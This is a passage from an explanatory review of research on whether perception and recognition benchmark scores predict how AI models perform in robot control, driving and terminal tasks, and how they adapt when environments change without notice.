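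Zhang and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on question-answering benchmarks. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine models, did worst on Calvin but best on SimplerEnv, where it succeeded in 58 of 96 attempts, against 56 for Qwen3VL-8B. That lead came entirely from stacking cubes, where KosMos-2 succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts and Qwen3VL-8B in none.

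The negative correlations are weak evidence that better question answering makes a robot worse. With only nine models, a measured correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.83 to 0.40. The question-answering score is also rough, because PaliGemma and KosMos-2 had results on only a few of the tests and the researchers lowered their scores to adjust for this. But the results count against a strong positive relationship on SimplerEnv like the one on Calvin.

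General training on images and text still improves a robot policy a great deal, even though the question-answering score is a poor guide to which trained model will act best. When Qwen2.5VL-3B started from random weights and learned only from the robot recordings, it completed an average of 1.38 tasks on Calvin instead of 3.86, and its success rate on SimplerEnv fell from 48% to about 16%. Two other models lost about as much.

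### Why extra training failed to help

If question-answering ability caused the success on Calvin, improving it should improve the robot's performance. Before training the policies as usual, Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of extra training designed for robots. One taught a model to point at places in an image, and others taught models to judge sizes and distances, answer questions about robot movements, and produce depth maps.

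Some of this training clearly taught the intended skill. Pointing improved by about 20%, and performance on one set of robot questions improved by 60%. But none of the seven versions beat its original model on Calvin, with losses ranging from 0.01 to 0.18 tasks. Changing the learning rate, a training setting, moved the same models' results by about 0.07, so the smaller losses may not be meaningful. The lack of any gain is more informative, because Calvin was the benchmark where question-answering scores had tracked success. That correlation may come from a common cause, such as differences between model families.

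A further experiment suggests that performance on robot tasks depends on adapting the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numerical features. When the researchers kept it fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5VL-3B's score on Calvin fell from 3.86 to 2.86 tasks, and PaliGemma-1's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Keeping the models' word representations fixed made little difference.

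Features that are good for naming things may lack what control needs. To answer whether there is a cup on the table, an encoder can discard the exact angle of the handle, but a gripper needs that angle to pick the cup up. The encoders might instead have struggled only because simulated pictures look unlike photographs. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3VL-4B extra practice at predicting a real robot's movements from real camera images, and then trained it as a policy for SimplerEnv:

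| Extra practice on control data | Success with encoder fixed in policy training | Success with encoder trained in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language part only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language part and vision encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

The rise from 27.6% to 45.7% suggests that the encoder had lacked information useful for control and could learn it from real images. However, the extra encoder training used the same collection of recordings as the policy training, so it was partly robot training done earlier. When policy training could also change the encoder, the extra training added only three successes in 96 attempts.

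### Different questions for different jobs

A recognition test might predict action better if its questions resembled the task the AI must perform. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,092 questions about robot tasks and compares eight models' answers with their success as robot policies. Scores on questions about objects correlated at 0.88 with success on the Calvin benchmark but at only 0.01 with success on Libero. Scores on questions about where to grasp an object and how to move it correlated at 0.05 on Calvin and 0.68 on Libero.

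Luo and colleagues conclude that such questions can help engineers choose a model for a robot, but their data don't independently support the result on Calvin. Their success rates match those in *VLM4VLA* after rounding, so they apparently come from the same runs, with the results for KosMos-2 and SimplerEnv left out.

The correlation of 0.88 also depends on a gap between two model families. The two PaliGemma models scored 17% and 18% on the object questions and did worst on Calvin, while the six Qwen models scored between 41% and 52% and did better. Among the Qwen models alone, the correlation is −0.23, so the object score would not have helped an engineer choose between them. The 0.68 on Libero is the highest of six correlations calculated for that benchmark, and with only eight models it could easily be due to chance.

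### Accurate information and a faulty policy

More accurate observations can coincide with worse behaviour. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, direct a real robot arm to open a mechanical puzzle. The puzzle had four moving parts that blocked one another, and the model had to work out how by trying to move them. In some trials o1 received camera images, and in others it received an exact description of each part's position.

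With images, o1 misjudged the result of its last action 22% of the time on average, against 5% with exact descriptions. It still solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials in each condition, reaching that success rate after 11 steps with images and 15 with exact descriptions. Ten trials are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference in steps. In a larger set of simulated trials with GPT-4o, Zenkri and Brock deliberately misreported the outcomes of some actions. Misreporting them 40% of the time raised the success rate from 23% to about 66%.

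This probably happened because the model tended to repeat the same sequence of moves, and false reports interrupted the repetition. A good policy would not have this problem, since it could ignore useless information. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded in every trial with exact descriptions, so the older language models had the facts they needed but used them badly.

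### Predicting an expert's actions from recordings

Some open-loop tests score actions instead of recognition. The system sees images recorded while an expert was driving, predicts how to steer, and loses marks when its steering differs from the expert's. Such a test is closer to driving than any recognition test, so its scores might predict driving performance well.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and tested them in the CARLA driving simulator, in a new town with unfamiliar weather. The networks' average squared steering error on recorded driving correlated with the share of trips they completed at only 0.39 in absolute value. That figure excludes the half of the results with the worst offline error, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, of two networks with similar errors on the recordings,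 one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single large mistake in a turn hardly affects an error averaged over thousands of images.

Codevilla and colleagues also point out that a steady error is more dangerous than a random one. A robot that alternates between heading 1° too far left and 1° too far right stays near the centre line. One that always heads 1° too far left is 17 cm off after 10 metres, although the average size of its error is the same.

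### How small errors compound

Error rates on recordings also leave out what happens after a mistake. Suppose a robot has learned by copying an expert, and at each of T steps it chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert would meet. Each bad step adds at most 1 to the robot's total loss. If the robot gets back on course immediately after every mistake, its expected total loss is at most εT.

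But a mistake may put the robot somewhere the expert never went, such as close to a wall and facing it. It has no examples to copy there, so it may go wrong on every remaining step. A mistake at step t can then cost up to T − t + 1, and the total is at most

Σ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT², summed from t = 1 to t = T

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that copying an expert adds at most εT² to the total loss. With an error rate of ε = 0.01 over T = 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, compared with εT = 1 for the robot that recovers. A bound of 100 rules nothing out, because 100 steps with a loss of at most 1 each can never exceed that total. With ε = 0.001 the bound would be 10, which does exclude the worst outcomes.

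A direct calculation shows what lies between these limits. If the robot has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it can expect to spend

Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37, summed from t = 1 to t = 100

of its 100 steps in trouble. The same 1% error on the recordings can thus mean 1 bad step or 37, depending on whether the robot can recover. An evaluator can test recovery on recordings only if they include views from off the expert's course. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras that faced to the sides, the correlation between steering error and driving rose from 0.39 to 0.77.

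### Planners that barely need the camera

A planner can also predict an expert's path without looking at the road. Zhiqi Li and others showed in 2024 that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration. That network would not detect a pedestrian stepping into the road. Guo, Wu and colleagues explain in *iPad* (2025) that this kind of shortcut works because about 75% of the situations in nuScenes involve nothing harder than driving straight ahead, so a car's recent motion is usually enough to predict where it will be in a few seconds.

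Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison between recordings and driving in harder traffic, using 82 variants of a driving model. Two measures that Codevilla and colleagues had found promising, with correlations of about 0.65, correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56.

Their own measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is unsure. For each image i, they run the model several times with random parts switched off and calculate the variance uᵢ of its answers. They then average

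uᵢ^γ × errorᵢ

over the recordings, where γ sets how much the uncertainty counts. A combination of such averages reached a correlation of 0.69. Aich and colleagues produced many of the 82 variants by switching off parts of a model while it drove, so the result may not carry over to systems of different designs.

### Scoring the consequences of a plan

Newer open-loop tests check what a planned path would lead to. One of them, NAVSIM, simulates a car following its planned path for four seconds while the other road users move as they did in the recording. Its original score is

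NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A crash reduces the whole score to zero, much as it can end a real trip.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published open-loop benchmark results for systems that were also tested on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA where other road users react to the car. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks, which compares only the order of the systems, was 0.90. The older open-loop measure, distance from the expert's path, was a much weaker predictor. Because it measures error, its rank correlation with the driving score should be close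 to −1. For seven systems the paper reports −0.36, although the values it lists give −0.14.

NAVSIM's ranking still put 3 of the 28 pairs of systems in the wrong order. The clearest case is SafeDrive, which had the best results of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying within the drivable area and maintaining a safe time to collision. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, 9 points behind a system that NAVSIM ranked below it. Bench2Drive scores vary by about 5 points from run to run, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

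Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Across the eight systems, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. Nearly all the systems already avoided collisions more than 98% of the time on NAVSIM, so they differed little on that measure. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by making SafeDrive less cautious.

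### What each study held fixed

The results disagree less than the correlations suggest, because the researchers varied different things:

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Systems | Conditions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | visual information | training routes and learning method | 3 main versions per task | new areas |
| Schreier and colleagues | object detector | planner | 16 | same simulator as in training |
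| Zhang and colleagues | whole vision-language model | robot recordings and training method | 9 | new colours, simulated images or new starting positions |
| Codevilla and colleagues | steering network and its training | speed control | 45 | new town and weather |
| Wang and colleagues | whole driving system | the two benchmarks | 8 | recorded traffic, then simulated traffic |

The most important difference is whether the policy uses the output that the benchmark evaluates. Schreier and colleagues' planner worked directly from the detected boxes, so a better detection score meant better input. In the *VLM4VLA* experiments, the question-answering score measured written answers that the model gave before robot training changed its weights, and the robot arm never used those answers.

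Poor recognition will spoil almost any policy, but once recognition is fairly good, other differences between systems can outweigh further improvements. On Calvin, general training added between 2.3 and 2.5 tasks to the score, while the best and worst of the nine trained models differed by only 1.0. Wang and colleagues cite a similar finding from Waymo, the driverless-car company. Within one family of models, lower error on recordings went with fewer failures in closed-loop tests, but this relationship did not hold between families.

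Small samples explain some of the disagreement but probably not all of it, because the plausible ranges for the two correlations don't overlap. The range for SimplerEnv ends at about 0.40, and the range for the 16 detectors starts at about 0.51. Changed conditions don't fully explain the rest. Explicit vision helped Zhou and colleagues' drivers in new areas, and question answering tracked success on Calvin, where the colours were new. But question answering didn't track success on SimplerEnv, which also changed how everything looked.

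If two robots share a planner and differ only in their detectors, the building manager has good reason to expect fewer collisions from the one with the higher recognition score, provided the detectors are equally fast and the score comes from similar surroundings. If the rest of their design differs too, the manager needs to watch both robots make deliveries. Nearly all the evidence linking better recognition to better action comes from simulators, so the manager would need to check even a strong correlation in the building itself.

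## Tests that change the environment without telling the system

If the building manager watches two robots deliver parcels during a week when nobody locks a door or moves a desk, the manager learns which robot is better at ordinary deliveries. Step 3 of the inference is the assumption that this robot will also cope when something changes. Researchers test this assumption by changing the environment without telling the system and comparing its success before and after.

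### Novelty and the SAIL-ON programme

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that the programme focused on novelty that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in a system's model of the world. By this definition, whether a change is novel depends partly on the system. If a corridor door is rehung to open the other way, the change is novel to a robot that assumes doors open away from it, but not to a robot that never uses the corridor.

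Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, drew on the plans for SAIL-ON to define the task more precisely. A system starts with the knowledge it needs for some range of environments. It then gets limited experience of an environment where "sudden, unannounced changes" have made the system perform worse. It has to find out when the changes happened and what revised knowledge would restore acceptable performance.

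Langley's example is an underwater vehicle that keeps veering to the right. Its monitoring software has to detect that it is off course, and its diagnostic software has to work out whether the cause is a cross-current or a misaligned propeller. The repair depends on the diagnosis, because a current calls for a controller that allows for currents, and a misaligned propeller calls for a new model of the propeller. Adapting therefore means detecting a change, diagnosing it and revising the plan, and a system's success rate alone won't show which of these stages it failed at.

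SAIL-ON scored detection separately from performance. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, uses two of the programme's detection measures. The first is the percentage of trials in which the system reports the change without raising a false alarm beforehand. The second is the average number of changed tasks the system needs before it reports the change. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scoring scheme that gives half marks to an agent that detects a change but understands it only well enough to abort the mission. A delivery robot that meets a locked door and brings the parcel back safely would deserve similar credit, but a plain success rate gives it none.

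Some of the programme's evaluations used the board game Monopoly. According to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), independent evaluators ran trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. During each trial they changed something in one game and kept the change for the remaining games. These are some of the results for one agent:

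| Change to the game | Detection accuracy | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% |
| Classes of object, hard | 48% | 28.9% |
| Attributes of objects, medium | 90% | 94.4% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% |

The agent did not always win more often after the kinds of change it detected more often. It detected only about a third of the hard changes of representation, yet it won more often than usual after them. It detected nearly half of the hard changes to the classes of object, but then won little more than the 25% expected of an average player in a four-player game. The win rates also depend on how each change affected the game, since some changes may have made winning easier.

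That agent played only Monopoly. Language models can now attempt almost any task on a computer, so researchers can ask the same question about general-purpose systems.

### How AGNI finds an assumption and breaks it

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested models that use a computer by typing commands. The models read only text, so a failure can't come from misrecognising an object.

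It is hard to choose a good change for such a test. The same task often has many solutions, so a random change may affect none of them, or may make the task impossible. The researchers' software, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), therefore starts from attempts that worked:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The same model reads those attempts and lists what they took for granted, for example that a certain folder accepts new files.
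3. AGNI designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions, builds the changed environment and writes a solution adapted to it.
4. AGNI keeps the change only if the adapted solution passes the task's own checks and the original solution fails them.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task without a hint. AGNI requires at least one success, and checks that the successful attempts met the change and adapted to it without cheating.

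If the change makes the folder read-only, an agent might restore write permission and then finish the task. Any legitimate way of reaching the original goal counts. Other changes alter what the agent can observe, what commands it can use, or how the computer responds to those commands.

Each task has an instruction I, an environment E and a grader G, which is a program that checks the result. Singh and colleagues compare three variants, where E′ is the changed environment and I* is the instruction with a description of the change added:

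- Original: (I, E, G)
- Hidden change: (I, E′, G)
- Disclosed change: (I*, E′, G)

The description says what has changed but not what to do about it. If P is the success rate on each variant, the adaptation gap is P(original) − P(hidden), as before. The disclosed variant allows two further measures:

disclosure gain = P(disclosed) − P(hidden)

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

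For example, suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of tasks with a hidden change, and 81% of tasks where it is told about the change. Its adaptation gap is 30 percentage points and its disclosure gain is 21, so telling it about the change recovers 70% of the drop in its success rate.

### Seven models before and after a hidden change

Singh and colleagues ran seven models on three sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. These are the results on 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals:

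| Model | Original | Hidden change | Adaptation gap | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |
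| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | |

After the changes, every model did worse on all three sets. On the other two, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

The table contains good news for step 3 as well. Models that did better on the original tasks mostly did better on the changed ones, much as models with higher accuracy on familiar pictures usually had higher accuracy on new ones. Correlations calculated from the published results show how closely original success tracks each of the other two figures:

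| Task set | Success after the change | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 0.92 | −0.69 |
| TB-Lite | 0.98 | −0.36 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.97 | −0.08 |

Ordinary competence therefore predicts success after a change much better than it predicts how much a model loses. On TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2, the two columns are compatible because the models differ far more in original success than in their losses. If the loss had nothing to do with original success, the correlation between success before and after would be

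r = s / √(s² + g²)

where s is the standard deviation of original success across models and g is the standard deviation of the gap. On Terminal-Bench 2 these are 26.3 and 7.2 points, which gives r = 0.96. A correlation of 0.97 there is almost exactly what one would expect if original success told us nothing about the loss. On Endless Terminals, s and g are about equal, at 12.5 and 12.6 points, so the formula gives only 0.70. The correlation there reaches 0.92 because the models with higher original success also tended to lose less.

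Ordinary scores are thus a reliable guide for choosing between GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3, but they would mislead someone choosing between GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because GPT-5.4-mini leads by 5 points on the original tasks and trails by 12 on the changed ones. Ordinary scores also couldn't have shown that the gaps on Endless Terminals would range from 15 to 49 points.

These correlations are rough because they come from only seven models, and the true value behind the −0.69 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.14. The gap also makes weak models look better, because they have fewer points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 12, but those losses were two-thirds of Mistral-Large-3's original 21% and less than a fifth of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 66%.

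AGNI's task selection probably helps GPT-5.5, since every task had to be one it could solve both before and after the change, but the changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made. They affected the other models too. Across the three sets, between 91% and 99% of attempts ran into the changed part of the environment, and at most 2.7% succeeded by bypassing it.

### Where adaptation fails

When Singh and colleagues told the models what had changed, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap (range 59.2% to 82.1%). Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, and the rest from failing to act successfully even when told.

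A model might not know what has changed because it never noticed anything wrong, or because it noticed and misunderstood. To separate these, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read the attempts on Endless Terminals turn by turn and label how far each one got. The table compares two of the models:

| Share of attempts in which the model | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
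| diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models noticed the change equally often. GPT-5.5 rarely failed at any later stage. Grok-4.20 failed most often at diagnosis. It diagnosed the problem in 69% of the attempts in which it had noticed something, revised its strategy in 85% of those it had diagnosed, and finished roughly 75% of those in which it had revised its strategy.

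GPT-5.5 judged its own attempts as well as its competitors', which might favour it. For the last row, fixed programs instead checked whether each task was complete, and that row shows the widest difference.

Weaker models also tended to repeat the approach that had just failed. More reasoning between commands helped some of them. GPT-5.4-mini's gap fell from 44.0 to 32.6 points as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, but Kimi-2.6's gap was smallest at low effort.

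### Training on changed environments

Comparisons between models can't show whether ordinary practice teaches a model to adapt, because the models differ in so many other ways. Singh and colleagues therefore trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on equal-sized collections of tasks that differed in how many hidden changes they contained. They tested it on other tasks from Endless Terminals:

| Training | Original | Hidden change | Adaptation gap |
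|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| 4,000 tasks, each in an ordinary and a changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Ordinary practice raised success on the original tasks by 21 points, but success after a hidden change by only 4. Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with changed ones raised success after a change by another 16 points and barely lowered success on the original tasks. This is the best evidence in the study against step 3, because the researchers controlled what the model practised.

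The result depends partly on the training method. The figures above come from a common method called GRPO, which reinforces attempts that score better than others at the same task. With another method, ECHO, training on ordinary tasks alone raised the post-change success rate from 7.1% to 26.3%, though the gap still widened to 42.4 points.

Singh and colleagues then asked the model to state the purpose of each action as it worked, choosing from executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising and verifying. Training it this way on the paired tasks raised its post-change success rate to 37.9%. Extra rewards for particular patterns of purposes added at most one percentage point, and one such reward lowered the rate to 25.1%.

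The gains are real, but they show less flexibility than they seem to. Although the test tasks were new to the model, the same software produced the changes in both training and testing. In Chollet's terms, some of the credit for the improvement may belong to the developers, who knew what kinds of change to expect. On TB-Lite, whose tasks came from a different source, the paired training raised success after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

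### Hidden rules that drift

AGNI makes one change before the agent starts work. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a rule while the agent is using it. In each of its 256 test episodes, the agent sees cases described by numbers and chooses one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. In a cybersecurity episode, for example, the numbers might include failed logins and data traffic, and the actions might range from doing nothing to disconnecting a computer.

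A hidden rule determines which action is best. It may add up several factors, require all of them to pass a threshold, require any one to pass, or go through them in order of priority. The agent can learn the rule by inventing cases and asking, as often as it likes, how well each action would do. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

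The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions. An agent that chooses at random averages 0%, and one that always chooses the best action scores 100%. Wang and colleagues also asked each agent to describe the rule before and after the change. They scored how completely and correctly the two descriptions captured what had changed, a measure they call change recognition.

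| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Different cases tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 |

Six of the models were doing clearly better than chance when the rule changed. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points on the next batch of cases and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level at the end of the episode. None of them therefore had a recovery time in the sense used for the robots at the rehung door.

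Wang and colleagues conclude that recognising what changed distinguishes successful agents better than how much they explore. The table supports this only weakly, because across all eight models accuracy correlates almost equally with change recognition (0.93) and with the number of cases tried (0.92). The difference shows up among the four best models, which rank in the same order on accuracy and change recognition but not on the number of cases tried.

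In a more convincing experiment, the researchers forced the agents to try a minimum number of cases. The average number they tried rose by more than half, but accuracy fell by 2 points on average. Trying more cases evidently doesn't help an agent that picks uninformative ones or doesn't draw the right conclusion from the results.

Accuracy rose in two other variations of the test. Keeping the rule fixed raised it by 6.2 points on average, and by 14.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Letting agents keep a record of the cases they had already decided, which the standard test erases, raised it by 9.4 points. Most agents could use evidence when they had it, but were worse at gathering it. Qwen3.8-27B, however, did worse with the record, apparently because it explored less and relied on evidence from before the change.

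The agents also found it harder to recognise that a factor's effect had reversed than that one factor had replaced another. In 17.7% of episodes they spotted both the factor that had dropped out and its replacement but missed the reversal. They made the opposite mistake in only 4.1%. A reversed factor is like the rehung door, because the robot already knows that the door matters but has to discard what it believes about it.

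Recognizing that an environment has changed differs from the recognition that a perception benchmark scores. The agents in *AdaExploreBench* receive every number in plain text, so they can read each case perfectly and still not know that the rule has changed. Because no single case contains the answer, an agent has to compare what its actions achieved at different times and infer a rule that explains the difference. A test of identifying what is in a picture doesn't score this kind of inference, however difficult the picture is.

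### Choosing where to look

A robot has the further problem that it often has to move before it can see the evidence. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,081 questions, set in simulated rooms, that an agent usually can't answer from where it starts. To find out whether a chestnut is inside a glass, for example, the agent may have to walk round the glass, look down from above, pick it up or empty it. It has 30 steps to answer.

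The researchers separated seeing from choosing what to see. In one condition the model received 30 views from a random path through the room. In another it chose its own movements. In a third it received the views from a correct sequence of movements, so that it only had to interpret them. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5, a model from 2025, alongside people who chose their own movements:

| Question | GPT-5, random views | GPT-5, own choice | GPT-5, correct views | People, own choice |
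|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one object inside another? | 42.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Are the objects touching? | 41.7% | 64.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| What changed while nobody was looking? | 41.2% | 51.4% | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| What shape do the objects form? | 20.4% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 74.3% |

On the first question, GPT-5 interpreted the decisive views almost perfectly but gained nothing from being free to look for them. It would score 95% on a perception benchmark that supplied those views, but a robot that relied on it to find them would be right less than half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 was better at choosing views and scored 67.5%, still 30 points below its score when given the correct ones.

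The last question shows that poor recognition can also be the obstacle. Even from the ideal viewpoint, GPT-5 could rarely tell whether three objects formed an equilateral triangle, so moving better could not have helped. Both models also had trouble with mirrors and sometimes reported objects in them that weren't there.

Hong and colleagues noticed that people looked for views that might prove them wrong, and became less confident when the evidence was ambiguous. The models tended to stick with their first answer and keep moving in the same direction. In one case, a model misidentified a piano as a cupboard, backed away to the left, and became more confident in that answer.

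### Robot arms in altered scenes

Robot policies face hidden changes that are more physical. Many researchers test these policies on Libero, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that *VLM4VLA* also used. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that Libero's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny differences in the objects' starting positions. A score above 90% on Libero therefore measures performance under familiar conditions.

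Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered one aspect of the scene at a time. These are the success rates for four of their ten policies:

| Policy | Unaltered | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting | Layout | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
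| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

π0-fast had the lowest ordinary score of these four policies but handled a moved camera best. OpenVLA-OFT did well with reworded instructions because it was largely ignoring them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually went for the original one, and its success rate dropped almost to zero.

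Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. After they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the table, the arm reached for the usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they moved objects to new positions, success fell from above 90% almost to zero for most policies. A newer policy, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. More training doesn't necessarily help. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy succeeded in none of five tasks after objects had swapped places, and its success rate stayed at zero after further reinforcement learning.

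Later policies handle many of these alterations better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75% on Libero and about 80% on the altered tasks of *LIBERO-Plus*, including 95% under new lighting but only 61% when the arm started in another pose. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six recent policies, and the most robust lost only 11 points. Varied training explains some of the progress. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of altered scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

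Most of these alterations test robustness more than adaptation. New lighting doesn't change what the arm should do, so a policy should ignore it. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) separates the two by comparing changes in how a scene looks with changes in what the arm has to do. In some trials, for instance, the container where the arm had to put an object was shut, so the arm had to open it first. In others, the container's state was unchanged, but the image made it hard to tell whether it was open or shut.

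The six policies in this experiment succeeded in 92% to 99% of normal trials. Ambiguous pictures lowered their success rates by 4 to 22 points, while changes that called for different actions lowered them by 51 to 58. The difference is hard to attribute to poor vision, because a shut container is plainly visible. But the result doesn't prove that the policies failed to detect the lid, since they may have detected it and been unable to combine opening and placing. Zhou and colleagues had seen a policy put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but fail when given both in one instruction.

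*LIBERO-VPro* also reports 200 trials of two of the policies on a real robot arm. The results were broadly the same as in simulation, and both policies did badly when a camera view was missing or the objects were in an unfamiliar arrangement.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure directly whether policies select the right action but fail to carry it out. It recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object. Across 50 simulated tasks, two versions of π0 approached the right object in 85% and 90% of trials but completed the task in only 30% and 49%. Unfamiliar conditions explain only part of this gap, because on the ordinary tasks the first version approached the right object in 99% of trials and succeeded in 48%.

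Poor recognition can still severely impair a robot's behaviour. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), four leading language models controlled robots under five kinds of alteration, and degraded images reduced performance most for all four. On a scale from 0 to 1, the performance loss ranged from 0.20 for the model listed as Opus to 0.77 for the one listed as Sol.

In most of these tests, the changes are made before the robot moves. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 20 kinds of change that happen during the task, such as an object shifting while the arm reaches for it. These lowered success by an average of 26.5 points across 17 policies. The effect of timing is hard to predict. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the place where an object had to go was changed before the task began, but in only 29.2% when it was changed halfway through. When the camera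 was changed instead, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of trials with the early change and 60.8% with the later one.

Success in unaltered trials was again a good guide to which policies would do better after a change. The correlation across the 17 policies is 0.94, or 0.79 without the two weakest. But six policies that succeeded in 95% to 98.5% of unaltered trials differed much more when changes occurred during the task, with success rates from 64.6% to 81.8%.

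## Whether perception scores and adaptation scores rise together

Robot policies that do well in ordinary trials mostly do well in altered ones too. A perception score might similarly predict adaptation without measuring it, because AI models that are good at one thing tend to be good at many others. A building manager could then use scores on a picture test to choose the AI model for a robot.

### One number for many benchmarks

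To look for a common ability, researchers put the scores of many models on many benchmarks into a table. They scale each benchmark so that its scores have the same spread, then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are k benchmarks and every pair correlates at r, it accounts for this share of all the variation in the table:

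(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in the standardized scores, so a single number per model captures most of the variation in the ten scores.

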